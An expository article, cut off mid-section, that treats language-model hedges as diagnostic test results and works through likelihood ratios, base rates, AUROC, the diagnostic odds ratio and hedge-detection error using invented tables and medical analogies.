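# AI Hedges as Diagnostic Tests for Error: Likelihood Ratios, Question Mix and Base Rates

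## Reading a hedge as a test result

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hedge their answers, using wording that expresses doubt. Asked for the year of a treaty, a model may reply plainly, "It dates from 1648", or with a hedge, "I think it dates from 1648, but I'm not sure". Suppose a reader asks a model two questions, gets one hedged answer and one plain one, and can't check either. The reader will presumably trust the hedged answer less. The question is how much less, and how much more the reader should trust the plain answer because it has no hedge.

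Readers often have little besides a model's hedges to help them judge whether an answer is wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model assigns probabilities to the words it produces, but users and the programs that act on its output see only the text.

Someone reading an AI's hedge is in much the same position as a doctor reading a lab result, and medicine worked out the arithmetic decades ago. In this analogy, each answer is a patient and error is the disease. A hedge is a positive test result, and a plain answer is a negative one. An attempted answer counts as an error if the reference standard marks it as wrong. The reference standard is whatever procedure is used to judge answers, such as an answer key or human raters. Abstentions, which are replies that decline to answer or only ask for clarification,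 are excluded because they offer nothing that could be wrong.

Researchers already treat other signals as test results. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice of computing an uncertainty score for each answer, picking a cut-off, and flagging every answer on the wrong side of it. A hedge also flags an answer, but the model writes the flag itself.

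### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions and an answer key finds 300 of the answers wrong. The model hedged 120 of those 300. It also hedged 70 of the 700 answers that were correct. (These numbers are invented, and chosen to divide neatly.)

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 120 | 70 | 190 |
| Plain | 180 | 630 | 810 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

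The base rate of error, e, is 300/1,000, or 30%. The hedge rate, h, is 190/1,000, or 19%. The 180 wrong, plain answers are silent errors, which give the reader no warning.

The columns give the two rates that describe the test. Sensitivity, s, is the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge, here 120/300, or 40%. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of correct answers that contain one, here 70/700, or 10%. Medical papers more often report specificity, which is 1 − f, or 90% in this case.

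The rows show how likely an answer is to be right or wrong once a reader knows whether it is hedged. Of the 190 hedged answers, 120 are wrong, so the positive predictive value is 63%. Of the 810 plain answers, 630 are correct, so the negative predictive value is 78%, and a plain answer still has a 22% chance of being wrong.

The share of wrong answers that are hedged is easy to confuse with the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and the two can differ widely. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main reference removed. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, yet 64.0% of their hedged answers were wrong. Someone who takes 24.7% as the chance that a hedged answer is wrong will trust hedged answers far too much.

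We can infer even less from the hedge rate alone. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. It got 67% wrong, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The sensitivity s could be anywhere from zero, if every hedge was on a correct answer, to 7.5/67, or about 11%, if every hedge was on a wrong one.

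### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A likelihood ratio compares the two columns. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it as the probability of a given test result in people who have the disease, divided by the probability of the same result in people who do not. A yes/no test has two such ratios. For the invented model they are:

- LR+ = s / f = 0.40 / 0.10 = 4
- LR− = (1 − s) / (1 − f) = 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67

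In this invented example, a wrong answer is four times as likely as a correct one to contain a hedge, and two-thirds as likely to have none. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result is equally common in both groups and so is no evidence about whether the answer is wrong. Deeks and Altman give the usual medical convention that ratios above 10 or below 0.1 count as strong evidence in most circumstances. Both ratios here are far from those thresholds.

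The ratios act on odds. Odds are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not, so a 30% chance of error is odds of 0.30/0.70, or 3 to 7. (Multiplying the probability itself would soon produce nonsense, since four times 30% is 120%.) The rule follows from the table. Out of N answers, N × e × s are wrong and hedged, and N × (1 − e) × f are correct and hedged. Divide the first by the second and N drops out:

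odds of error given a hedge = [e / (1 − e)] × [s / f]

The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks for a hedge, and the second is LR+. For a plain answer, replacing s and f with 1 − s and 1 − f in the same division gives the prior odds times LR−. This is Bayes' rule in odds form, which says that post-test odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The corresponding probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

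So the reader with two answers can now do the sum. Both start at odds of 3/7, or 0.43.

- Hedged: 0.43 × 4 = 1.71, and 1.71 / 2.71 = 63%.
- Plain: 0.43 × 0.67 = 0.29, and 0.29 / 1.29 = 22%.

These match the rows of the table. The chance of error rises from 30% to 63% with a hedge and falls to 22% without one.

Deeks and Altman give an example of a much stronger test. In a study of obstructive airway disease, 28.4% of patients with the disease had smoked for at least 40 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year), compared with 1.4% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is about 20, so a smoking history that heavy raises a 10% probability of disease to 69%.

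Their example has four smoking categories, each with its own likelihood ratio, and they warn that reducing several categories to a yes or no may lose information. The same applies to the wording of a hedge. "Probably" and "I'm really only guessing" could each have their own ratio, given enough answers to estimate them.

### Why not just report how often hedged answers are wrong?

The positive predictive value looks like the more useful number, since it is exactly what the reader wants to know. The trouble is that it belongs to one set of questions. Keep the invented model's hedging fixed at s = 40% and f = 10%, and change only how often it is wrong:

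| Base rate of error | Hedge rate | Hedged answers that are wrong | Plain answers that are wrong | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% | 7% | 4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 19% | 63% | 22% | 4 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 28% | 86% | 50% | 4 | 0.67 |

Most hedged answers to easy questions are right, and half of the plain answers to hard questions are wrong. The model's hedging is the same in the top and bottom rows, but someone comparing them by predictive value alone might conclude that the model had become much better at flagging its errors.

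This problem is common in medical testing. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* follows 1,000 people through a test for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The test catches 79% of cases and falsely flags 20.5% of healthy people. Those two figures give an LR+ of 79/20.5, or 3.9, about the same as the invented hedge's. But only 8.4% of the people have the condition, so 188 of the 254 positive results are false alarms and about 26% are correct.

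Deeks and Altman say predictive values "can rarely be generalised beyond the study", and recommend likelihood ratios because a doctor can combine them with whatever prior probability fits the patient. Some studies cannot measure predictive values directly even for their own setting. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that investigators who recruit sick and healthy people separately choose the proportion of sick people, so the data do not reflect the real prevalence. Similarly, someone who builds a test set for language models from questions that models tend to get wrong chooses the base rate of errors.

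The table assumes that s and f are fixed, but in practice they can also change with the mix of questions, and the likelihood ratios can change with them. Medicine calls this a spectrum effect. The reader also needs a base rate before applying a likelihood ratio.

### Discrimination and calibration

Likelihood ratios measure discrimination, which is how well a signal separates wrong answers from correct ones. Much of the literature on model confidence instead measures calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A signal can have one without the other. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence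 doesn't help identify the errors. A model that hedges every answer also fails to discriminate, because s and f are both 100% and LR+ is therefore 1.

Hedges are hard to assess for calibration because "I think" comes without a number. Readers have to supply one, and their numbers vary widely. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood the word "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Even if readers agreed on a number, whether the hedge was well calibrated would depend on the base rate of error. If readers take "I think" to mean about 70% sure and the base rate is 30%, the phrase is badly overconfident, because the invented model's hedged answers are right only 37% of the time. With a base rate of 10%, they are right 69% of the time, so the phrase is almost perfectly calibrated even though the model uses it in the same way.

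The most common summary of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen correct one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet on such a pair, where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is a certain win. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so raising every confidence score by the same amount would not change it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note.

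The AUROC compares wrong answers with correct ones in pairs. With a yes/no hedge, most pairs are ties, which earn half credit under the convention that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes. In the invented data, only the wrong answer is hedged in 36% of pairs (0.40 × 0.90), only the correct answer is hedged in 6%, and the other 58% are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.36 + 0.58 / 2 = 0.65. The general formula for a yes/no test is (1 + s − f) / 2, where s is the share of wrong answers that are hedged and f is the share of correct answers that are hedged.

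Yona and colleagues find that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Those values come from confidence signals that researchers extract by other means, such as comparing several answers to the same question. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones. Unprompted wording has done worse. Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 from a three-level code for how sure an answer sounded. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on MRI physics and scanner operation, hedging across 5,460 free-text responses from four models scored about 0.50. For a yes/no hedge, that would mean s = f and both likelihood ratios equal 1.

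AUROC also combines the two test results into one figure, so it can't distinguish a model with informative hedges from one with informative plain answers. A second model that hedged 90% of its wrong answers and 60% of its correct ones would also score 0.65, but its LR+ would be 1.5 instead of 4, and its LR− would be 0.25 instead of 0.67. A hedge from the second model would therefore be weaker evidence of an error than a hedge from the first, while a plain answer would be stronger evidence that the answer was correct.

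### Where the medical analogy is loose

Unlike a thermometer, which is separate from the patient, a language model produces both the answer being tested and the hedge that serves as the test. As one consequence, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the identical answer from a user. Updating a model can also change both its error rate and its hedging, so a likelihood ratio applies only to the version on which it was measured. Even for that version, the ratio may not be constant, since Ulmer and colleagues found that five commercial models' use of uncertainty expressions depended heavily on the subject and on the conversation so far.

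The reader also cannot adjust how readily the model hedges (its operating point), and so has only one pair of values for s and f. A laboratory, by contrast, can lower the cut-off for a high blood sugar reading, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed cases.

Developers can change the point at which a model hedges, sometimes unintentionally. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after direct preference optimization. This method trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, here based on another language model's ratings. Across three benchmarks, "appears to be" and its variants became 2.1 times as common after training, and "seems to be" became 4.1 times as common. Unlike high readings on a blood test, hedges can become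 more common because the rater favored them.

The last difference is that people also hedge for reasons other than being unsure. Ulmer and colleagues list politeness, deference to someone of higher status, and avoiding blame if the claim turns out false. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, doctors giving bad news may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Models learn to write from text full of such hedges, and later training can add more caution.

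The likelihood ratios still work in this situation, because they measure how often hedges and errors occur together, whatever produced the hedges. But polite hedges make a hedge weaker evidence of error. Suppose the invented model began adding a polite "I think" to half of its plain answers, chosen at random. Sensitivity would rise from 40% to 70%, but the false-positive rate would rise from 10% to 55%, so LR+ would drop from 4 to about 1.3. LR− would stay at 0.67, since the remaining plain answers would be a random half of the old ones.

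## Why a hedge and its absence carry unequal weight

In the invented example, a hedge multiplied the odds of error by 4 and a plain answer multiplied them by 0.67. These figures are hard to compare directly because ratios below 1 must fall between 0 and 1, while ratios above 1 have no upper limit. Multiplying by 0.67 is the same as dividing by 1.5, so the hedge shifts the odds by a factor of 4 and the plain answer by a factor of only 1.5.

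### Evidence on a log scale

Logarithms turn those factors into amounts. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, defines the weight of a piece of evidence as the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds. With natural logarithms, the invented model gives:

- Hedge: ln LR+ = ln 4 = 1.39
- Plain answer: −ln LR− = ln 1.5 = 0.41

(ln LR− is negative whenever a plain answer lowers the odds of error, so the minus sign gives its size.) A hedge therefore provides about 3.4 times as much evidence as its absence.

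Alan Turing used the same scale during the Second World War in a procedure for breaking the German Enigma cipher. His unit was the ban, a factor of ten in the odds. Good puts the smallest weight of evidence a person can discern at about a tenth of a ban, or one deciban, or perhaps half that. The hedge in the invented example is worth 6.0 decibans. The plain answer is worth only 1.8, so a reader could easily miss its effect.

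On this scale, a reader updates by adding the weight of the evidence to the logarithm of the prior odds, which gives the logarithm of the post-test odds. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* points out, a given result moves the log-odds by the same amount whatever the reader believed beforehand, so the two weights describe the test without reference to any base rate. The weights of several pieces of evidence can also be added, but only if each takes account of the evidence already counted. If a model nearly always writes "probably" after "I think", then "probably" adds almost nothing, and a reader who gives both phrases full weight counts the same evidence twice.

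### The s + f rule

It is possible to tell which result is stronger without any logarithms. Suppose that s, the share of wrong answers with a hedge, is larger than f, the share of correct answers with one. The hedge is the stronger evidence when LR+ is larger than 1/LR−:

s / f > (1 − f) / (1 − s)

Multiply both sides by f(1 − s), then rearrange:

s(1 − s) > f(1 − f)

s − f > s² − f²

s − f > (s − f)(s + f)

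1 > s + f

The last step divides by s − f, which is positive by assumption. So the hedge is stronger evidence than its absence if s + f is below 1, equally strong if it is exactly 1, and weaker if it is above 1. For the invented model, s + f = 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, which is well below 1, so the hedge is stronger.

The sum s + f is twice the hedge rate a model would have if exactly half of its answers were wrong. Whichever result would be rarer in that case, a hedge or no hedge, is the stronger evidence.

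For medical tests, s + f can be above or below 1. In the smoking study that Deeks and Altman use, it is 0.284 + 0.014, or about 0.30. Heavy smoking was strong evidence of obstructive airway disease, but its absence was weak evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.73, because most people with the disease never smoked that much. For a patient with a 10% chance of the disease, the absence of heavy smoking lowers the chance only to about 7.5%.

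*The diagnostic odds ratio* (Glas, Lijmer and colleagues, 2003) gives figures for scans that radiologists used to look for metastases in the lining of the abdomen in patients with suspected ovarian cancer. The table below covers two of the scans. The first five columns come from the published figures, with f as 1 minus the specificity, and the two logarithms are calculated from the published ratios.

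| Scan | s | f | LR+ | LR− | ln LR+ | −ln LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 69% | 7% | 10 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| MRI | 95% | 20% | 4.8 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

For ultrasound, s + f is 0.76, and a positive scan is about twice as much evidence as a negative one. For MRI, s + f is 1.15, and a negative scan is stronger evidence than a positive one. In language models' final answers, s + f tends to be below 1, as with ultrasound, so a hedge is stronger evidence than its absence. In reasoning traces, the text that some models produce before answering, s + f tends to be above 1, as with MRI, so the absence of a hedge is the stronger evidence.

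The rule compares the two results of one test, so it can't rank the hedges of two different models. Neither can f alone. Medical students learn to use a highly specific test to rule a disease in and a highly sensitive one to rule it out, but Boyko (1994), in *Ruling Out or Ruling In Disease with the Most Sensitive or Specific Diagnostic Test*, found that this shortcut does not always lead to the highest probability of disease after a positive result or the lowest after a negative one.

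EMCrit, a website on emergency medicine and critical care, has a neat counterexample. One test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and another has 30% and 90%. The more specific test ought to be better at ruling disease in, but both have an LR+ of 3. Translated to hedges, a model that hedges only 10% of its correct answers may look as though it saves its hedges for real trouble. If it also hedges only 30% of its wrong answers, its hedges are no stronger evidence than those of a model that hedges 30% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. (The plain answers do differ. Their LR− is 0.78 for the model that seldom hedges and 0.14 for the other.)

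### Limits set by the hedge rate

A model's hedge rate h and error rate e aren't enough to calculate either likelihood ratio, but they do put a limit on one of them.

Take a model that hedges less often than it errs, so that h is below e. The answers that are both wrong and hedged make up e × s of all answers, and there can't be more of them than there are hedged answers. So e × s is at most h, and s is at most h/e. Since 1 − f can't be larger than 1, dividing by it can't make 1 − s any smaller, which gives:

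LR− = (1 − s) / (1 − f) ≥ 1 − s ≥ 1 − h/e

Suppose a model hedges 5% of its answers and gets 20% wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 have a hedge and 200 are wrong. In the best case, all 50 hedges are on wrong answers, so s is 50/200, or 25%, and LR− is 0.75. The 950 answers without a hedge still include 150 errors. The absence of a hedge therefore lowers the chance of error only from 20% to 15.8%, even though a hedge raises it to 100%.

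In practice, some hedges fall on correct answers. If 20 of the 50 hedges were on wrong answers and 30 on correct ones, LR+ would be 2.7 and LR− would be 0.94. Plain answers would be wrong 18.9% of the time, so a reader would have almost no reason to trust them more than the average answer.

The limit also applies to the *Columbia Journalism Review* test, in which ChatGPT got 67% of its news identifications wrong and hedged 7.5% of its responses. LR− was therefore at least 1 − 7.5/67, or 0.89. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, 64% of the unhedged answers would have been wrong.

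Now take a model that hedges more often than it errs. Even if it hedges every wrong answer, the remaining hedges have to go on correct ones. Those make up at least h − e of all answers, out of a total of 1 − e that are correct, so f is at least (h − e)/(1 − e). And s can't exceed 1, so:

LR+ = s / f ≤ (1 − e) / (h − e)

If a model hedges 75% of its answers and gets 20% wrong, the likelihood ratio of a hedge can be at most 0.80/0.55, or about 1.45. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 have a hedge. In the best case, these include all 200 wrong answers, which leaves 550 hedges on correct ones. A hedged answer then has a 26.7% chance of being wrong, not much above the 20% base rate. However, the 250 unhedged answers would all be correct, so the absence of a hedge would be conclusive evidence that an answer is right.

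A perfect test, with a hedge on every wrong answer and on no correct one, is possible only if the hedge rate h equals the error rate e. But equal rates don't show that the test is good. A model that hedged a random 20% of its answers and got 20% wrong would have both likelihood ratios at 1.

The same percentages often settle which result is stronger, again assuming that s is larger than f. The hedge rate is an average of s and f, weighted by the shares of wrong and correct answers:

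h = e × s + (1 − e) × f

The hedge rate h is the average of s and f, weighted by e and 1 − e. If the model is right more than half the time, 1 − e is larger than e, so h is at least e × (s + f). When h is below e, s + f must therefore be below 1, and the hedge is the stronger evidence. The average also gives more weight to f, the smaller of the two rates, so h is at most (s + f)/2. When h is above 50%, s + f must therefore be above 1, and the plain answer is the stronger evidence. When h is between e and 50%, either could be stronger, and only the full table can show which.

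### The rarer result moves the probability further

Looking for a hedge sorts the answers into two piles without changing how many are wrong. The chances of error in the two piles therefore have to average back to the base rate, once each pile counts in proportion to its size:

h × (chance that a hedged answer is wrong) + (1 − h) × (chance that a plain answer is wrong) = e

The left-hand term, e × s, is the share of all answers that are hedged and wrong. The right-hand term, e × (1 − s), is the share that are plain and wrong. They add up to e, the share of all answers that are wrong. In the invented data, 19% of answers are hedged and 63.2% of those are wrong, while 81% are plain and 22.2% of those are wrong. The two terms are therefore 12% and 18%, which makes e 30%.

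It follows that h times the rise after a hedge equals (1 − h) times the fall after a plain answer. The rise here is 33.2 percentage points and the fall is 7.8, a ratio of about 4.3, which is also the ratio of plain answers to hedged ones (81 to 19). The rarer result moves the probability further. If a model seldom hedges, a hedge can raise the probability of error a lot, but each plain answer can lower it only a little.

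This differs slightly from the s + f rule, because percentage points and log-odds measure different things. In Arbital's example, going from 1% to one in a million is a far longer step in log-odds than going from 11% to about 10%, though each is a drop of roughly one percentage point. The two measures also rank the MRI results from Glas and colleagues differently. Of the 175 patients scanned, 41 (23%) had metastases. A positive scan raised the probability by 36 points, to 59%, and a negative scan lowered it by 21 points, to 2%. Positive scans moved the probability further because they were rarer, even though a negative scan was stronger evidence in log-odds.

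The order can reverse with a different base rate. If 70% of the patients had metastases, and s and f stayed the same, a positive scan would raise the chance by 22 points, to 92%, and a negative scan would cut it by 57 points, to 13%. The weights of evidence would not change. Someone deciding whether to check a particular answer therefore needs the change in percentage points, while the log scale is better for describing how a model hedges.

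### What a single summary number leaves out

Glas and colleagues recommend the diagnostic odds ratio as a single measure of a test's performance. It is LR+ / LR−, or equivalently the odds of error for a hedged answer divided by the odds of error for a plain one. For the invented model it is 4/0.67, or 6. It doesn't depend on the base rate if s and f stay constant. It is also easy to get from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome. If the only predictor is whether the answer has a hedge, the diagnostic odds ratio is the mathematical constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the hedge's coefficient.

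On the log scale, division becomes subtraction, so:

ln DOR = ln LR+ + (−ln LR−)

The diagnostic odds ratio thus records the total evidence in the two results, with no record of how much belongs to each. Here are two invented models that share a total, both with an error rate of 20%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| s | 30% | 95% |
| f | 5% | 70% |
| Hedge rate | 10% | 75% |
| LR+ | 6.0 | 1.36 |
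| LR− | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 60% | 25% |
| Plain answers that are wrong | 16% | 4% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.625 |

An editor with time to check 100 answers out of 1,000 would prefer Model A, because 60 of its 100 hedged answers are wrong, though its other 900 answers contain 140 silent errors. Someone who wants answers that are safe to use unchecked would prefer Model B, which has only 10 silent errors in its 250 plain answers, though its 750 hedges do little to narrow down where the other 190 errors are.

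The match arises because Model B's s is 1 minus Model A's f, and its f is 1 minus Model A's s. Model B's LR+ is therefore 1/LR− for Model A, and its LR− is 1/LR+ for Model A, so the two weights of evidence swap and their sum stays the same. Any yes/no test in which s differs from 1 − f has a counterpart of this kind.

Glas and colleagues acknowledge that two tests with identical diagnostic odds ratios can have very different consequences for patients, and that the measure is less useful when the aim is to rule a disease in or out. In their own comparison, MRI has a diagnostic odds ratio of 77 and ultrasound has 31, which they take as showing that MRI performs best at finding these metastases, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap a great deal (18 to 340 and 15 to 67). Yet a positive ultrasound has an LR+ of 10, about twice that of a positive MRI, so a doctor who wanted to confirm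 metastases would have reason to choose ultrasound.

A weak test can also have a respectable-looking odds ratio. *Limitations of the odds ratio in gauging the performance of a diagnostic* (2004) describes a marker with an odds ratio of 3 that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people and finds only 25% of people with the disease. From those figures, LR+ works out to 2.5 and LR− to 0.83. A hedge that performed like this would be absent from three out of four wrong answers, though researchers might well report that hedged answers had "three times the odds" of being wrong.

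The AUROC loses the asymmetry in a different way. Counting pairs of answers as before, with half credit for ties (pairs in which both answers have a hedge or neither does), gives:

AUROC = s(1 − f) + ½[sf + (1 − s)(1 − f)] = (s + 1 − f) / 2

For a binary signal such as a hedge, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as Muschelli (2019) shows in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*. An AUROC of 0.625 therefore means only that s (the share of wrong answers that are hedged) is 25 percentage points higher than f (the share of correct answers that are hedged). If a model has s = 25% and f = 0, every hedge marks an error. If it has s = 100% and f = 75%, the AUROC is the same, but a hedge has an LR+ of 1.33 and an unhedged answer is always correct.

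The half credit for ties matters a good deal here. In Muschelli's example table, the usual formula gives 0.604, while counting ties as failures gives 0.364. Two commands in the statistics package Stata returned these values for the same data. A reader who saw only 0.364 might conclude that the test was worse than a coin flip.

An ROC curve plots s on the vertical axis against f on the horizontal axis. A yes/no hedge gives a single point, which most software joins by straight lines to the bottom-left and top-right corners. The line to the bottom-left corner has a slope of s/f, which is LR+, and the line to the top-right corner has a slope of (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is LR−. The graph shows both likelihood ratios separately, but the area under the lines combines them into one number. Muschelli adds that the lines give the false impression that other pairs of s and f are available, when the test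 has only one operating point.

Researchers disagree about how useful the AUROC is in general. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that the true- and false-positive rates on an ROC curve are not relevant to choosing a treatment, because a doctor needs the chance of disease given the result. That goes too far, since a doctor who has a base rate can calculate that chance from s and f. The criticism is stronger when applied to the area alone, because nobody can recover s and f from it. In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) defend the AUROC against an earlier attack, but say it shouldn't be the only metric used. For a yes/no hedge, anyone who can calculate the AUROC already has s and f, and so can report both likelihood ratios beside it.

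## Deciding what counts as a hedge

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires first sorting the answers into hedged and plain, which is harder than it sounds. A program searching for the word "may" would find it twice in the reply "The treaty took effect in May 1648, though historians may disagree about who gained most." But the first is a month, and the second expresses doubt about a side issue rather than the date. The reply "1648, if memory serves" does express doubt about the date, but a short list of hedging words would probably leave that phrase out.

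The person or program that sorts answers into hedged and unhedged is a detector, and it is part of the test, just as a laboratory's method is part of a blood test. Two detectors can give different values of s and f for the same answers without either being wrong. A program that flags answers by searching for 20 words therefore needs likelihood ratios measured with those words, while a person reading the answers needs ratios based on which answers people judge to be hedged.

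### Word lists, model judges and human raters

Word lists take little computation and give the same result every time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) prints one in full. Its hedges include "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear". A separate list contains boosters, words such as "certainly" and "clearly" that stress confidence. The program that counts these words matches only whole words, so it doesn't find "may" inside "maybe". It also ignores a match if "not", "no" or a similar word appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident. But that rule would also discard the hedge in "No, it might be 1648". The hedge list leaves out "I think" and "I'm not sure" because the researchers wanted only words that nearly always signal doubt in their material.

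A longer list of hedges helps less than one might expect. *FACTWASH* (2026), a paper on AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, describes a list whose recall (the share of real hedges it finds) rose from 25% to 92% on the text its developers could see. On separate sentences that experts had labelled, its recall was only 62% to 66%, because the developers had in effect fitted the list to the first set of texts.

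Lists also ignore how a word is used. "No doubt" contains "doubt", and "but" often marks a simple contrast, as in "The war began in Bohemia but ended in Westphalia". (Dictionaries built for one model's reasoning traces are an exception, since "but" can mark a change of mind there.) Ignoring usage can reverse a finding. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) compares keyword scoring with a language model's classification of sentences by public commentators. For the economist Kenneth Rogoff, negative statements were associated with emphatic certainty under keyword scoring. Under the language model's classification, which took negation and multiple meanings into account, they were associated with hedging, with a correlation of 0.88.

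A language model used as a judge can recognize expressions of doubt that a word list omits. On 200 held-out sentences, the model-based detector in *FACTWASH* found 17 percentage points more of the hedges than the word list did, and about the same share of the sentences each method flagged were false alarms.

Judges tend to treat caution as doubt. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high school student's experiment on prompts and hedging, used GPT-4o-mini to score responses from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (excessive hedging). The model gave a 1 to a response that said water boils at 100°C at sea level and added that the boiling point can change with atmospheric pressure, although that caveat casts no doubt on the answer. On a sample of 100 responses, the model's scores matched a human rater's 67% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time.

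A judge's instructions can also define hedging as something other than doubt. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), which covers questions about human rights, counts a response as hedging if it offers multiple perspectives. A model could do that with full confidence in its facts. The instructions also give the judge extra categories for things that resemble hedging, such as raising an opposing view to refute it. The researchers then discarded those categories, which reduced false positives.

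Human raters are the natural standard for hedges that people will read, but they disagree with each other. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected five ratings of how confident each of 10,000 model-written sentences sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. They dropped ratings far from the average for the sentence's intended level of confidence, and kept only the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. They thought even "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

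On those 1,622 sentences, GPT-5's ratings were typically about 14 points from the human average, while those of a small model trained on human ratings were about 7 points off. (These are square roots of the published mean squared errors, 183 and 51.) The small model had an advantage because it learned from the same pool of raters. The filter had already removed the sentences on which people disagreed most, so ordinary answers are probably harder to rate.

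Politeness is a problem for all three kinds of detector. "You may also want to check the archives" expresses no doubt about the answer, so it is not a hedge. A polite "I think" is still a hedge if it sounds like doubt. A rater who leaves it out because it is polite is measuring a different test from the one most readers will apply.

### What detection errors do to the ratios

Return to the invented model, which hedged 120 of its 300 wrong answers and 70 of its 700 correct ones. Suppose the detector misses 30% of the hedges, or wrongly flags 10% of the plain answers, or does both:

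| Detector | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 120 | 70 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Misses 30% of hedges | 84 | 49 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Flags 10% of plain answers | 138 | 133 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| Both mistakes | 102 | 112 | 2.1 | 0.79 |

Missed hedges don't change LR+, because s and f both shrink by 30%, but they weaken LR− by putting some hedged answers in the plain pile. False alarms weaken LR+ by adding plain answers to the hedged pile. They leave LR− unchanged because they remove the same fraction of wrong and correct answers from the plain pile.

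In general, if the detector finds a share d of the real hedges and wrongly flags a share a of the plain answers, then

measured LR+ = [d × s + a × (1 − s)] / [d × f + a × (1 − f)]

The result always lies between the true LR+ and the true LR−. So if hedges are more common on wrong answers, detection errors make a hedge look like weaker evidence of error than it is. They can make it look like evidence of a correct answer only if the detector flags plain answers at a higher rate than hedged ones.

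Published checks of detectors often leave out *a* and report only recall, which is *d*, and precision, which is the share of flagged texts that actually contain hedges. Precision is a predictive value, so it depends on how common hedges are in the test material. In *FACTWASH*, the same word list had a precision of 0.89 on the full test set and 0.97 on a subsample with a different balance of sentences.

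All this assumes that the detector is equally accurate on wrong and correct answers. If it finds 90% of the hedges on wrong answers but only 60% of those on correct ones, it flags 108 wrong answers and 42 correct ones, and LR+ rises from 4 to 6. This could easily happen if a judge can see the answer key, since knowing that an answer is wrong makes "I think" sound more doubtful. The person or model looking for hedges should therefore not be told which answers are wrong.

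Mistaking hedged answers for abstentions also distorts the ratios, because those answers drop out of the table. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) compares an automatic abstention detector with the majority view of human annotators on 100 responses. They disagreed on 16, and in 13 of those cases the detector wrongly labelled the response an abstention, mostly because its judge gave too much weight to hedging language. Some of these responses discussed missing information at length but still ended with a definite answer. If a judge removed 30% of the invented model's hedged answers in this way, LR+ would rise slightly, to 4.4, while LR− would weaken to 0.73.

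The amount of text searched also matters, because longer responses have more chances to contain an irrelevant "may" or "could". Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of containing one. A detector that searches only the sentence with the answer wrongly flags 5% of plain answers. If the chances are independent, one that searches ten sentences wrongly flags about 40%, and the invented model's LR+ drops from 4 to 1.4.

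### A likelihood ratio for each wording

Even a perfect hedge detector doesn't settle how to treat answers without a hedge. "It dates from 1648" and "It certainly dates from 1648" both count as unhedged, but the second may be more or less reliable than the first. A yes/no test gives both the same LR−.

The alternative is to give each level of wording its own ratio, as Deeks and Altman did for levels of smoking:

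LR(level) = P(level | wrong) / P(level | correct)

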